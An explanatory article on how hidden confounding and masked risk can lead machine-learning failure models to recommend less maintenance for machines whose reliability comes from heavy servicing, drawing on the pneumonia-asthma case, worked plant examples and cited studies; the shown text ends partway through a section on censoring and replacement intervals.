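# How AI can mistake well-maintained machines for safe ones: hidden confounding in industrial maintenance and safety

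## The pneumonia model and its counterpart in a factory

Operators of factories, power stations and other industrial plants record the maintenance their machines receive and the breakdowns that still happen. Machine-learning systems, which find statistical patterns in past records and apply them to new cases, can use these records to forecast which machines will fail soon. Operators then use the forecasts to decide which machines to service and which can wait. A known problem arises when a machine that would often break down without maintenance gets so much of it that it hardly ever fails. Its record then looks like that of a naturally reliable machine, and a system that learns from the record may rate the machine as safe enough to service less.

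This family of problems is usually called hidden confounding. In maintenance, a confounder is a factor that influences both how much maintenance a machine gets and how often it fails. It is hidden when it is missing from the data. The clearest example of the error comes from a 1990s medical project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

### Asthma as a sign of safety

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh set out to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives lower cost as the motive. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) puts the cost of an American hospital case in 1994 at $7,517 and that of a home case at no more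 than $421.

The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals, whose stays ended between July 1987 and December 1988. The analysis used 46 features of each patient from the start of the stay, including age, other diseases, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. In all, 1,542 patients (10.86%) died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight kinds of model from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

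One of the methods produced rules that a person can read. A typical rule put patients under 23 at low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the method also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, but no doctor would conclude from it that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and treatment there was so effective that their death rate fell below average. The introduction to a 2024 interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal adds that people with asthma tend to seek help as soon as they notice symptoms.

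The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, a web of weighted connections that people can't interpret directly. Researchers compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On the 14,199 patients, the network beat logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, by about 0.02. On another pneumonia dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, which probably overstates the network's advantage. Those figures match the ones in a 2005 paper by Cooper and colleagues, where logistic regression scored about 0.83 on smaller training sets but dropped to 0.77 on the full one. The models in that paper predicted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as death.

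The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The rules had picked up the asthma pattern, so the network surely had too. The researchers knew several ways to fix that error, but they worried about the ones they could not see. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had also made the asthma mistake, but anyone could find the weight responsible and change it.

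The asthma rule and the reason for it come from a 2015 account, written some twenty years after the event, though Caruana had worked on the project himself. The 1995 paper on the rule learner prints other rules but not this one, and the 2015 account gives no count of the asthmatics who went to intensive care. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a newer kind of model on the same 14,199 patients. This model gives each feature its own risk curve and adds the curves up, with extra terms for some pairs of features. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and its term for asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. Its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had remarked on in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or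 more aggressive care explains those effects as well, but they had not yet looked into it.

### Risk under current practice and underlying risk

It is easy to confuse how often patients of a certain kind die under their current care with how often they would die if that care changed. For machines, *risk under current practice* is how often machines of a certain kind fail with the care they now get, and *underlying risk* is how often they would fail without it. A *masked risk* is a high underlying risk that looks low in the data because protective measures work.

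A little notation makes the gap exact. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write X for what the records hold about a case, D for the decision that someone took about it, and Y for the outcome. An ordinary predictive model estimates the average outcome given X. If D can take several values d, that average breaks up as follows:

E[Y | X] = Σ P(D = d | X) × E[Y | X, D = d], summed over the possible decisions d

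The prediction is thus an average of the outcomes under each past decision, weighted by how often people made that decision in similar cases. If doctors send nearly all asthmatics to intensive care, the model's prediction for asthmatics is in effect their death rate in intensive care. To discharge a patient safely, a doctor instead needs E[Y(home) | X], where Y(home) is the outcome if the patient goes home. The 14,199 records could not provide this because they covered only patients in hospital.

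The pneumonia models correctly estimated patients' risk of death under current practice, but the project meant to use them to predict what would happen if patients were treated at home. The researchers were well aware of the difference. Ambrosino and colleagues had wanted their model to sort patients into "outpatient therapy" and "admit", but their data only allowed it to sort them by risk of dying as inpatients, so they renamed the classes "low risk" and "high risk". To link outcomes in hospital to outcomes at home, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed in 1997 that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They would have preferred data from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but they rejected such a trial as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

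The assumption fails for patients with asthma, though it may hold quite well for others. A young patient with mild pneumonia does well in hospital mostly because the illness is mild, and will probably do well at home too. The 2005 paper by Cooper and colleagues cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which doctors who could see the output of a mortality model used fewer hospital resources without harm to their patients. The trial is good evidence that such models can help on the whole, but we can infer little from it about a small group with a masked risk, especially as the doctors remained free to use their own judgement.

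The same paper shows how much a result can depend on the assumption. Its network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, and five of those 394 (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, and five of those (1.8%) had a bad outcome. The network therefore looks at least as safe as the doctors and much cheaper, and the paper estimates a national saving of about $1.48 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital. A footnote acknowledges that nobody knows how they would have fared at home, and the paper assumes they would have fared the same. In support of its result, the paper notes that the network recommended home treatment only for patients at very low predicted risk and took many other features into account. A strict cutoff does guard against errors in borderline cases, but it can miss a risk masked by care, because care that works well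 enough can bring the predicted risk below any cutoff.

### Mediator and confounder

Intensive care is strictly a *mediator*, a step on the path by which one thing affects another. It is easy to mistake for a hidden confounder because it affected survival and none of the 46 features recorded it.

The causal diagram connects asthma to death by two routes. The direct route raises the risk of death, because asthma narrows airways already affected by pneumonia. The other route passes through intensive care, where doctors send asthmatics, and lowers the risk. The data recorded asthma and death but not intensive care, so the models learned the combined effect of both routes. In these hospitals, the protective effect was larger than the harmful one.

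A confounder sits elsewhere in such a diagram, with arrows to both the treatment and the outcome. If the question were how intensive care affects survival, asthma would be a confounder, because it sends patients to intensive care and also endangers them directly. It would not be hidden, because it is in the record, and an analyst could deal with it by comparing asthmatics only with other asthmatics. A hidden confounder would be something the record leaves out. For example, a doctor might order intensive care because a patient looks far sicker than the chart suggests, and that unrecorded sickness would also make death more likely. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, an official's impression of a person's demeanour.

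Factories have plenty of true confounders. Vanderschueren's lecture slides, *Prescriptive Maintenance*, use the example of a machine's age. Older machines tend to get more maintenance and to fail more. Extra maintenance may well go with fewer failures within each age group, even though it goes with more failures in the pooled data. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An analyst can correct for age if the records include it. The confounder is hidden if the records lack age, or if the real reason for the extra work was a noise that a technician heard in a bearing.

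When the machines in the worst condition get the most maintenance, maintenance itself looks useless or even harmful, a bias known as *confounding by indication*. When maintenance is a mediator, a dangerous condition prompts care that prevents failures, so the condition looks harmless, even if maintenance doesn't appear in the analysis. Either mistake can lead to advice to service machines less. Analysts can address a missing confounder by measuring it. For a mediator of this kind, a useful model has to include maintenance as a decision and predict what would happen under each option, because maintenance is what the operator proposes to change.

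"Hidden confounding" is still a usable label for the whole family of problems, as long as readers don't take it to mean that adding another machine characteristic to the data will always fix them.

### From patients to machines

*Preventive maintenance* means servicing or replacing a part before it fails, either on a schedule or when its condition calls for it. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Predictive Maintenance in the Steel Industry* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for work done at fixed intervals whatever the state of the equipment, and calls this arguably the most common policy in industrial plants. *Predictive maintenance* means using data to forecast failure and scheduling the work accordingly. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) reviews two kinds of forecast, the remaining useful life of a part and the probability of failure within a set period. A *policy*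 is the rule for deciding which machine gets which maintenance.

With these terms the pneumonia case carries over piece by piece.

| In the hospital | In the factory |
|---|---|
| A patient with pneumonia | A machine in service |
| Asthma | Harsh duty, such as heat, grit or heavy load |
| Intensive care | Heavy servicing, with short intervals and early replacement of parts |
| Death | Failure |
| Treatment at home | A longer service interval |

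A hypothetical plant has two groups of identical pumps, one moving clean water and the other moving gritty slurry. Grit wears out seals, so the maintenance crew changes the seals on the slurry pumps every few weeks but inspects the water pumps only once a year. The slurry pumps may then fail less often than the water pumps. If so, a model trained only on what each pump moves and when it fails will associate slurry with reliability. That association holds in this plant as long as the crew keeps changing the seals. If the plant then changes them less often because the slurry pumps' predicted risk is low, it withdraws the maintenance that kept the risk low, just as the hospital would have withdrawn the care that protected the asthmatics by sending them home.

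Servicing in a factory usually produces work orders and invoices, but these records are not always in the data used to build a model. Vanderschueren, Boute and colleagues note in *Failure prediction vs. maintenance prescription* that public maintenance datasets typically contain no information on maintenance interventions. Like the pneumonia models, a model using such a dataset is built from records of the condition and the outcome but not of the care.

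In some ways the analogy is weaker than the table suggests. Engineers can open a machine and measure the wear. They can run a spare part on a test bench until it breaks to see how long it lasts without maintenance, which no hospital could do with a patient. They often know from physics, independently of the failure records, that grit destroys seals. A machine can also fail, go back into service and fail again, so a single unit can yield many observations. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning*, studied industrial contracts with as many as 185 failures in one running period. Where a breakdown costs only money, the ethical objection to a randomised trial mostly disappears, but it remains where a failure could injure someone. Vanderschueren and colleagues also warn that randomising maintenance across machines can be prohibitively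 expensive or unfeasible.

In other ways the analogy is stronger. A stated aim of predictive maintenance is to lower costs, and an obvious way to do that is to cut work that seems unnecessary. Under the contracts just mentioned, the provider maintains a client's machine for a price fixed in advance and pays for the servicing, failures and major overhauls itself, so it saves money on every service visit it can safely drop. A provider that counts its failures properly may find that it should do more maintenance. But it is still actively looking for machines that can do with less, and a machine with a masked risk will look like one of the best candidates.

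Uniform schedules add to the difficulty. In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, Caruana describes a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. If the staff never deviate, the records contain no untreated patients, and no model can learn from them what the aspirin does. Likewise, if a plant always follows the manufacturer's service intervals, its records contain no machines serviced on a different schedule. Damage from a longer interval is also easier to miss. A patient at home who gets worse can call a doctor, but a pump wears unnoticed unless it has a suitable sensor or someone inspects it.

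### Evidence from industry

A search of research preprints found no documented case in which a learned system relaxed a factory's maintenance because good maintenance had masked the risk, and failures followed. The search did not cover accident investigations, operators' internal files or the trade press, where such a case is more likely to appear. Even there, a case might go unnoticed, because an investigator who finds a worn seal will record it but may have no reason to ask how the service interval was set. The step from the hospital to the factory is still an inference. It depends on the two settings having the same structure, and nobody has shown how often that structure leads to harm in practice.

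The nearest thing to industrial evidence is a 2022 study by Vanderschueren and colleagues, later published in a journal as *Optimizing the preventive maintenance frequency with causal machine learning* (2023). It uses more than 4,000 real maintenance contracts, covering seven types of machine up to 39 years old at the start of the contract. The researchers did not know how the provider had set the amount of maintenance. They point out that the provider might have learned from experience which machines fail often without frequent maintenance, and serviced those more. That tendency to fail would be a true confounder, like the age of the machine.

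The working paper by Vanderschueren, Boute and colleagues, also based on more than 4,000 such contracts, estimates from each contract's recorded characteristics how likely the machine was to get a high level of maintenance. The estimates differ between the machines that got it and those that did not, so the provider did not assign maintenance at random. This is evidence for the arrow in the diagram from a machine's characteristics to its maintenance, but it does not show how strongly the same characteristics influenced failures.

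The 2022 study has only simulated evidence on that point. Nobody can observe how a machine would have fared under a different schedule, so Vanderschueren and colleagues used data on real machines but generated the failures and overhauls from a formula in which more maintenance always helps. A neural network that ignored the bias in past maintenance chose schedules that cost on average 11% more than the best possible ones, while a method that corrected for the bias came within 7%. Ignoring the bias therefore raised costs modestly. The increase might be larger in an actual plant, because the experiment contained no hidden confounder. The simulated failures depended only on recorded characteristics, maintenance and random noise.

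## How good outcomes under heavy maintenance become advice to do less

Masked risk makes a dangerous kind of machine look safe, while confounding by indication makes maintenance look useless or harmful. Both can lead a model to recommend less servicing, but they come from different gaps in the records. The worked examples below use invented plants, with round numbers for easy arithmetic.

### Masked risk: pumps in corrosive duty

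A hypothetical plant runs 1,000 pumps. Of these, 200 move a corrosive liquid and get intensive care, with frequent inspections and early seal changes. The other 800 move clean water and get standard care.

| | Corrosive duty | Clean duty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pumps | 200 | 800 |
| Present care | Intensive | Standard |
| Failures a year with present care | 4% (8 pumps) | 8% (64 pumps) |
| Failures a year if all had standard care | 40% (80 pumps) | 8% (64 pumps) |

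An analyst trains a model on duty type and failures alone. The model estimates a failure risk of 4% for pumps in corrosive duty and 8% for pumps in clean duty, and both figures are correct under current practice. A manager who wants to save on intensive care then asks which pumps could do with less, and the model ranks the corrosive-duty pumps first. Moving them to standard care raises their failures from 8 to 80 a year and the plant's total from 72 to 144. The failure log had no record of the 72 failures a year that intensive care had been preventing.

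The ranking reverses only if intensive care prevents more than four-fifths of the corrosive pumps' failures, because on standard care they would fail five times as often as the clean pumps. In this plant, intensive care prevents nine-tenths. If it prevented seven-tenths, the corrosive pumps would fail at 12% and the model would still rank them as riskier, though it would understate the gap. The worst errors are therefore most likely where a crew understands a hazard and controls it well.

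*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls it dangerous to advise treating patients less because their risk is low under current care. Besides the asthma case, it discusses QRISK3, a model that British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. The model's developers ignored statins that patients started after the study began, so a person can appear to be at low risk because similar people went on to take the drug.

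Maintenance can also mask a risk when the schedule isn't heavy. Suppose a model uses a pump's readings in January to predict whether it will fail by December. If a certain reading usually leads the crew to intervene by March, few pumps with that reading will fail, and the model will learn to associate that reading with a low risk of failure.

Any engineer would catch the mistake if the data had only two duty types and a word like "corrosive" in it. It is harder to catch when a model has dozens of inputs and the corrosive duty appears only as a building number or a supplier code. In the pneumonia data, a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients, and nobody remarked on it for about twenty years.

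### Confounding by indication: machines that run rough

Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, half of which run rough. Technicians can hear and feel the roughness, but nobody records it. Extra service halves any machine's yearly failure rate, from 30% to 15% for a rough one and from 4% to 2% for a smooth one. The technicians sensibly give this service to 80% of the rough machines and 20% of the smooth ones.

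| | Extra service | No extra service |
|---|---|---|
| Rough | 60 of 400 fail (15%) | 30 of 100 fail (30%) |
| Smooth | 2 of 100 fail (2%) | 16 of 400 fail (4%) |
| All machines | 62 of 500 fail (12.4%) | 46 of 500 fail (9.2%) |

The factory's records contain only the bottom row. In those records, machines that get extra service fail a third more often, so a model trained on them would predict that ending the service would cut failures from 108 a year to 92. Failures would actually rise to 170, because 150 rough machines and 20 smooth ones would fail.

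The bias grows as technicians get better at choosing which machines need service. If they serviced 60% of the rough machines and 40% of the smooth ones, the failure rates would be 9.8% with service and 14.4% without. Service would then appear to prevent about a third of failures, when it really prevents half. If they serviced 80% of the rough machines and 20% of the smooth ones, service would appear to increase failures.

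A model from New Zealand shows the same pattern in real data. Its developers used the records of more than 400,000 primary-care patients to predict the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, with blood-pressure medication as one of the inputs. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a woman who smokes and takes the medication. Her predicted risk is 11%, but it falls to 8% if the user changes the medication entry to "no". This difference is not a reason for her to stop taking it. Van Geloven and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the patients' risk.

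Recording more about each machine doesn't always close this gap. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for research on medicines, points out that doctors choose a treatment by the outcome they expect. The resulting bias is hard to measure because each expectation is one professional's judgment about one patient. A technician who services a machine because it "doesn't sound right" has made the same sort of forecast, and the work order will probably list the job without mentioning the concern that prompted it.

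The timing of the care sometimes reveals the bias. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a Finnish study in which men who took diuretics, which make the body shed water, at first appeared to die of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of other men. The ratio was highest, at 3.17, among men who had taken low doses for a year or less before observation ended. A drug that caused deaths would more likely do so after long and heavy use, so the pattern suggests that doctors were prescribing diuretics in response to illness. Likewise, if machines with one recent extra service fail more often than machines that have had extra service for years, the recent service was probably a response to trouble.

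### When maintenance looks better than it is

Records can also make maintenance look more effective than it is. Well-run plants tend to service their machines more, and they may also have skilled operators, clean oil, good spare parts and managers who act on complaints. All of these can reduce failures independently of the servicing.

In a third invented example, a company has 500 machines at a well-run plant, where 5% fail each year, and 500 at a badly run plant, where 20% fail. It introduces an extra service that has no effect. The well-run plant gives the service to 80% of its machines, and the badly run plant gives it to 20%. Across the company, 8% of the serviced machines fail and 17% of the rest. An analyst whose data don't show which plant a machine belongs to would conclude that the service more than halves failures. That error usually wastes money, but it becomes dangerous if the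 company pays for the service by cutting operator training that was preventing failures.

Medical researchers call the equivalent pattern the healthy adherer effect. *The Relationship Between Bisphosphonate Adherence and Fracture* cites a combined analysis of eight trials in which patients who took a placebo faithfully had a 44% lower death rate than those who did not. The pills contained no drug, so the difference must have come from the patients, who presumably looked after themselves in other ways or were already healthier.

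*Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who took their placebo as directed also had better outcomes for motor vehicle and workplace accidents. An analyst can run a similar check on factories by looking for links between maintenance and outcomes it could not have affected, a method known as a negative control. If plants that change pump seals more often also have fewer forklift collisions, good management probably explains part of the apparent benefit of the seal changes. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for new researchers, lists negative controls among the ways to partially address unmeasured confounding.

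A pattern in American factories may be partly of this kind. *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance* (Thomas and Weiss, 2020) reports a survey of manufacturers for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It compares the quarter of plants that relied most on reactive maintenance (repair after a breakdown or a drop in performance) with the quarter that relied on it least. Machines at the most reactive plants were down for 13.0% of planned production time, compared with 4.0% at the least reactive. The defect rates were 3.3% and 0.2%.

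Maintenance can hardly explain all of that. Across the survey, respondents attributed only about 2% of defects to reactive maintenance, and eliminating those would barely change a defect rate. The share could be higher at the plants with the most breakdowns, and managers may not know where their defects come from. But the two groups also differed in other ways. The least reactive plants shipped more than three times as much by value as the most reactive, and 89.5% of them worked mainly to order, compared with 50% of the most reactive. Thomas and Weiss caution that plants may take several measures against defects and downtime at once.

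There may also be reverse causation. Frequent breakdowns force a plant to spend more of its effort on repairs, so a high share of reactive maintenance is partly a consequence of failure.

### Telling which way the bias runs

The gap in failure rates between serviced and unserviced machines is the sum of two quantities:

observed difference = effect of the service on the machines that got it + difference in underlying risk between the two groups

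In the factory with rough machines, service cut the serviced group's failure rate from 24.8% to 12.4%. The unserviced machines failed at only 9.2%, so service looks harmful by 3.2 percentage points. This is because the serviced group's failure rate would have been 15.6 points higher than the unserviced group's without service, and service removed only 12.4 points of that gap. In the company with two plants, service had no effect. The serviced machines would have had a failure rate 9 points lower anyway, so the whole observed benefit is bias.

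People who know the plant can often work out whether a factor missing from the data makes maintenance look better or worse than it is, even though nobody can read the underlying risk of serviced machines from the records. They can ask whether the factor goes with more or less maintenance, and whether it goes with more or fewer failures among machines that get the same maintenance. If it goes with more of both or less of both, maintenance looks worse than it is. If it goes with more of one and less of the other, maintenance looks better.

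| Factor missing from the records | Maintenance | Failures at equal maintenance | How maintenance looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness that technicians hear | More | More | Worse than it is |
| Light use, so that crews leave the machine alone | Less | Fewer | Worse than it is |
| Good management of the plant | More | Fewer | Better than it is |
| A harsh, remote site that crews seldom reach | Less | More | Better than it is |

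The rule gives the direction of the bias from one factor, but not its size. When factors bias the result in different directions, an analyst needs a rough idea of how strong each one is. The rule also can't show whether maintenance will appear harmful, since a very useful service can still look fairly useful when the estimate is biased against it.

Confounding can make maintenance look both better and worse than it is within one survey. *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, a follow-up by Thomas and Weiss on the same 71 usable responses, found that plants relying less on reactive maintenance had 52.7% less unplanned downtime. Good management would produce a difference in that direction. Among those plants, the heavier users of predictive maintenance had less downtime and fewer defects, but they lost 1.17% of sales to maintenance-related delays,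 compared with 0.55% for the lighter users. Thomas and Weiss suspect that firms adopt predictive maintenance because their products and customers are sensitive to defects and delays, which would be confounding by indication at the company level. They call these comparisons anecdotal because the groups are small.

Government safety inspections provide firmer evidence, because some were assigned at random. Many inspectors go to workplaces with recent accidents or complaints, so in ordinary records inspections are often associated with higher injury rates. Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator also picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. It found that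 inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 17.7%.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) described other biases that have close parallels in maintenance. Injury rates usually drop after a sudden spike, whether or not anyone intervenes. If the spike prompts an inspection, an analyst who compares rates before and after will credit the inspection with a drop that would have happened anyway. The same inspections can therefore look harmful in a comparison between workplaces and too effective when one workplace is followed over time. Extra service given to a machine after an unlucky month can also look more effective than it was, for the same reason.

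Differences in record-keeping can also introduce bias. Inspectors often order companies to keep fuller injury logs, which raises the number of recorded injuries even if actual injuries don't increase. To avoid this, Levine and his co-workers took their figures from workers' compensation claims. Plants with advanced maintenance may similarly log small faults that other plants never notice. Thomas and Weiss offer this as one explanation for the slightly higher fault costs among heavy users of predictive maintenance.

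Levine also warned about selection by results. Members of a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates far below their industry's average, but they need a low rate to join and stay, so their record would look good even if the programme achieved nothing.

Masked risk needs a different check, because the analyst is comparing kinds of machine and the data may not include maintenance at all. The warning sign is a kind of machine with few failures and a lot of maintenance. Such machines may be dangerous but well maintained, or they may get more maintenance than they need, and the analyst can't tell which from failure counts alone.

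### Why a good test score does not reveal the error

Developers usually judge a model on a held-out test set, a portion of the records they keep back from training. If the test set comes from the same plant and period as the training data, it reflects the same maintenance. In the pump example, about 4% of the corrosive pumps and about 8% of the clean ones in the test set will have failed, as the model predicts.

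The wrong ranking even scores better on the test. On the pump data, the model that puts clean pumps at higher risk has an AUC of about 0.55. A model that correctly ranked the corrosive pumps as more dangerous under standard care would score about 0.45, which is worse than chance. It would also look badly calibrated, because it would predict a 40% failure rate for pumps with an observed rate of 4%. A developer who chose the model with the better test score would discard the one that could have prevented the mistake.

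Vanderschueren and colleagues point out in their 2023 article that when a model predicts a machine's failures at different levels of maintenance, the records can be used to check only the prediction for the level the machine actually received.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) makes this point formally for medicine, using a rule that assigns treatment by comparing a model's prediction with a threshold. Introducing such a rule harms a group of patients exactly when it takes away a treatment that helps them or adds one that hurts them. That condition doesn't include the model's accuracy on past data, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the rule is harmless, even if the data come from another hospital. The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past practice of treating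 everyone or no one, but the reasoning carries over to the pumps. Withdrawing intensive maintenance from them does damage because the maintenance was working, however accurate the model is.

Testing at another plant will expose the error only if that plant maintains its machines differently. If it gave its corrosive pumps standard care, the model would predict 4% when the actual figure was 40%. The model will pass again if both plants follow the same manufacturer's schedule. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) makes the related point that models predicting whether a patient will have an event before treatment starts stay accurate only where doctors assign treatment much as they did in the original data. Similarly, a model that predicts failure before the next service will understate the risk once the interval between services grows.

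Maintenance engineers have also run into this problem. In *A maturity framework for data driven maintenance*, Rijsdijk, van de Wijnckel and Tinga (2024) built two systems for detecting and identifying faults, one from past measurements and the other from an engineering model of the device. Both made the correct decisions on the validation data, but only the engineering model had cause and effect built in. The system based on measurements needed separate assumptions about what causes what. Rijsdijk and colleagues conclude that nobody can compute a true model from past measurements alone.

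In the factory with rough machines, for example, machines that went without extra service have a 9.2% probability of failure. If the factory withheld the service from every machine, the probability across all machines would be 17%. A test set drawn from the records can confirm only the 9.2% figure.

Published comparisons of models have the same limit. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on data from 10,000 computer-controlled machine tools, 3.3% of which failed. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, cut costs by 70.8%, while a model with an explicit causal structure cut them by 66.4%. Dhande and colleagues note that conventional methods cannot reliably tell causes from chance associations. A ranking by savings under existing conditions therefore does not show which model would do better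 if maintenance changed.

Collecting more records of the same kind can make a false finding look certain. With 1,000 machines, the apparent harm from extra service in the technician example is 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 7.0. A careful analyst would call that inconclusive. With 100,000 machines and the same servicing habits, the interval shrinks to between 2.8 and 3.6, which excludes zero.

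Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, used simulations to show that a treatment can look harmful because sicker patients receive it more often. They generated thousands of intensive-care patients, gave the sicker ones a treatment more often, and then adjusted for illness with a severity score, as a researcher would. In one set of runs, the treatment had no effect on survival and the severity score predicted death with an AUC of 0.70. When sicker patients were only mildly favoured for treatment, about half of the simulated studies with 1,000 patients wrongly found that the treatment was harmful. When they were strongly favoured, nearly 90% did. With 10,000 patients, the rate of false findings rose towards 100% in both cases.

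A better severity score did help. When the score had an AUC of 0.76, the studies generally avoided false results, although large studies of a different patient population needed 0.85. This suggests that a good measurement of machine condition would help a factory more than many more years of the same logs.

### Adding maintenance as an input

Giving the model the maintenance records too can correct for masked risk, provided that the plant has sometimes maintained machines of the same kind differently.

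In the pump example, every corrosive pump gets intensive care and every clean pump gets standard care. Because duty and care always change together, a model cannot separate their effects using this data alone. One model might attribute the whole difference in failures to duty and predict that corrosive pumps would still fail at 4% on standard care. Another might attribute it all to care and predict 8%. The true rate is 40%, but a model that predicted it would fit the records no better than the other two.

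Suppose instead that a staff shortage had left 20 randomly chosen pumps, out of the 200 on corrosive duty, on standard care for a year. About eight of the 20 would have failed. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval, about 19% to 64%, is far above the 4% under heavy care. Even this little variation in care means that a model with duty and care as inputs could learn that corrosive duty under standard care is dangerous. A model with only duty as an input would still miss the danger, because the corrosive pumps as a group would fail at 7.6%, just under the 8% for clean pumps.

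The random selection of the 20 pumps matters. If the crew had picked the pumps in the best condition for standard care, fewer than eight would probably have failed, and the records would understate the danger. Confounding by indication would then add to the problem of masked risk.

For the rough machines, adding maintenance as an input produces the bad advice. Without it, the model can only give every machine the average risk of 10.8%, which provides no reason to skip servicing. With it, the model gives 12.4% for serviced machines and 9.2% for the others, so a user who changes the entry from "serviced" to "not serviced" sees the predicted risk fall, as in the blood-pressure model. The missing input is roughness. If the factory had recorded it, an analyst could adjust the comparison for it.

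Training the model only on unserviced machines doesn't solve the problem either. It would again predict 9.2%, because most of those machines run smoothly, while the true rate without service for the whole factory is 17%. Van Geloven and colleagues report a similar practice in medicine. In a review of 58 studies on predicting outcomes with heart-lung support machines, all used only patients who had received the treatment, though the stated main purpose of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

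Some extra inputs introduce a new error. Service often reduces vibration, and lower vibration goes with fewer failures. If a model includes both the service and a vibration reading taken after it, the reading can account for the benefit, and the service will seem to do nothing. Something similar happened with a British model of covid-19 deaths, built on the records of more than 17 million adults, in which smoking appeared to lower the risk. Van Geloven and colleagues think a likely reason is that the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes. The model's developers had warned against interpreting its figures as causal effects, but policymakers at first thought smoking was protective, and France almost excluded smokers from measures to shield vulnerable people.

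Even when the records contain every confounder, an ordinary model can make poor predictions. In their simulations, Vanderschueren and colleagues also varied how strongly a machine's characteristics determined its maintenance. The neural network without a correction for this bias predicted failures accurately when they assigned maintenance at random. Its predictions and schedules got worse as maintenance depended more on the machine's characteristics, because the data then held fewer examples of some combinations, such as failure-prone machines with little maintenance. The method that corrected for the bias stayed about equally accurate throughout, but it too relies on the assumption that no confounder is hidden, which Vanderschueren and colleagues say nobody can test from the data.

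Newer tools make it easy to ask a model what would happen under different maintenance. *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about industrial equipment, with a module for what-if questions. Its developers have tested it offline on four benchmark datasets and are preparing a pilot inside commercial software agents. They call the module's answers "surrogate risk estimates, not proven causal effects", but an operator who sees only the answer may not know that. If a tool of this kind learned from the factory with rough machines and had no record of the roughness, it could predict that skipping the extra service would lower risk from 12.4% to 9.2%.

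## Parts replaced before they fail, and what the records then lack

The examples so far compared failures over a single year. An operator who wants to replace parts less often also needs to know how the chance of failure grows as a part ages, but good maintenance removes the evidence. If a crew replaces every part at 2,000 hours, no part reaches 4,000 hours, and the records contain no data on how likely parts are to fail at that age.

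If someone replaces a part before it fails, or observation ends first, an analyst does not see when the part would have failed. Statisticians call this *censoring*. It is a particular problem for models that forecast *remaining useful life*, the time left until a part fails. *Leaf It to Renewal* (Koutas and Straub, 2025) defines this as the part's age at failure minus its present age. If a part left service in working order, nobody knows its age at failure, so a model has no correct answer to learn from. *SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) reports that most predictive-maintenance datasets are heavily censored and contain few machines that ran to failure.

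### Extending an interval beyond the records

Engineers often describe wear-out with a Weibull distribution, a formula in which the failure rate can rise with age. Take an invented part whose chance of failing by age T, in hours, is

1 − exp(−(T/10,000)³)

The part's failure rate grows with the square of its age, so it is four times as high at 4,000 hours as at 2,000. The plant replaces the part at 2,000 hours, by which time 0.8% of these parts have failed. A simple model might assume that the average failure rate over those 2,000 hours continues.

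| Replacement age | Parts that fail first | Model's forecast | Failures per million running hours | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 0.8% | 0.8% | 4 | 4 |
| 4,000 hours | 6.2% | 1.6% | 16 | 4 |
| 6,000 hours | 19.4% | 2.4% | 34 | 4 |

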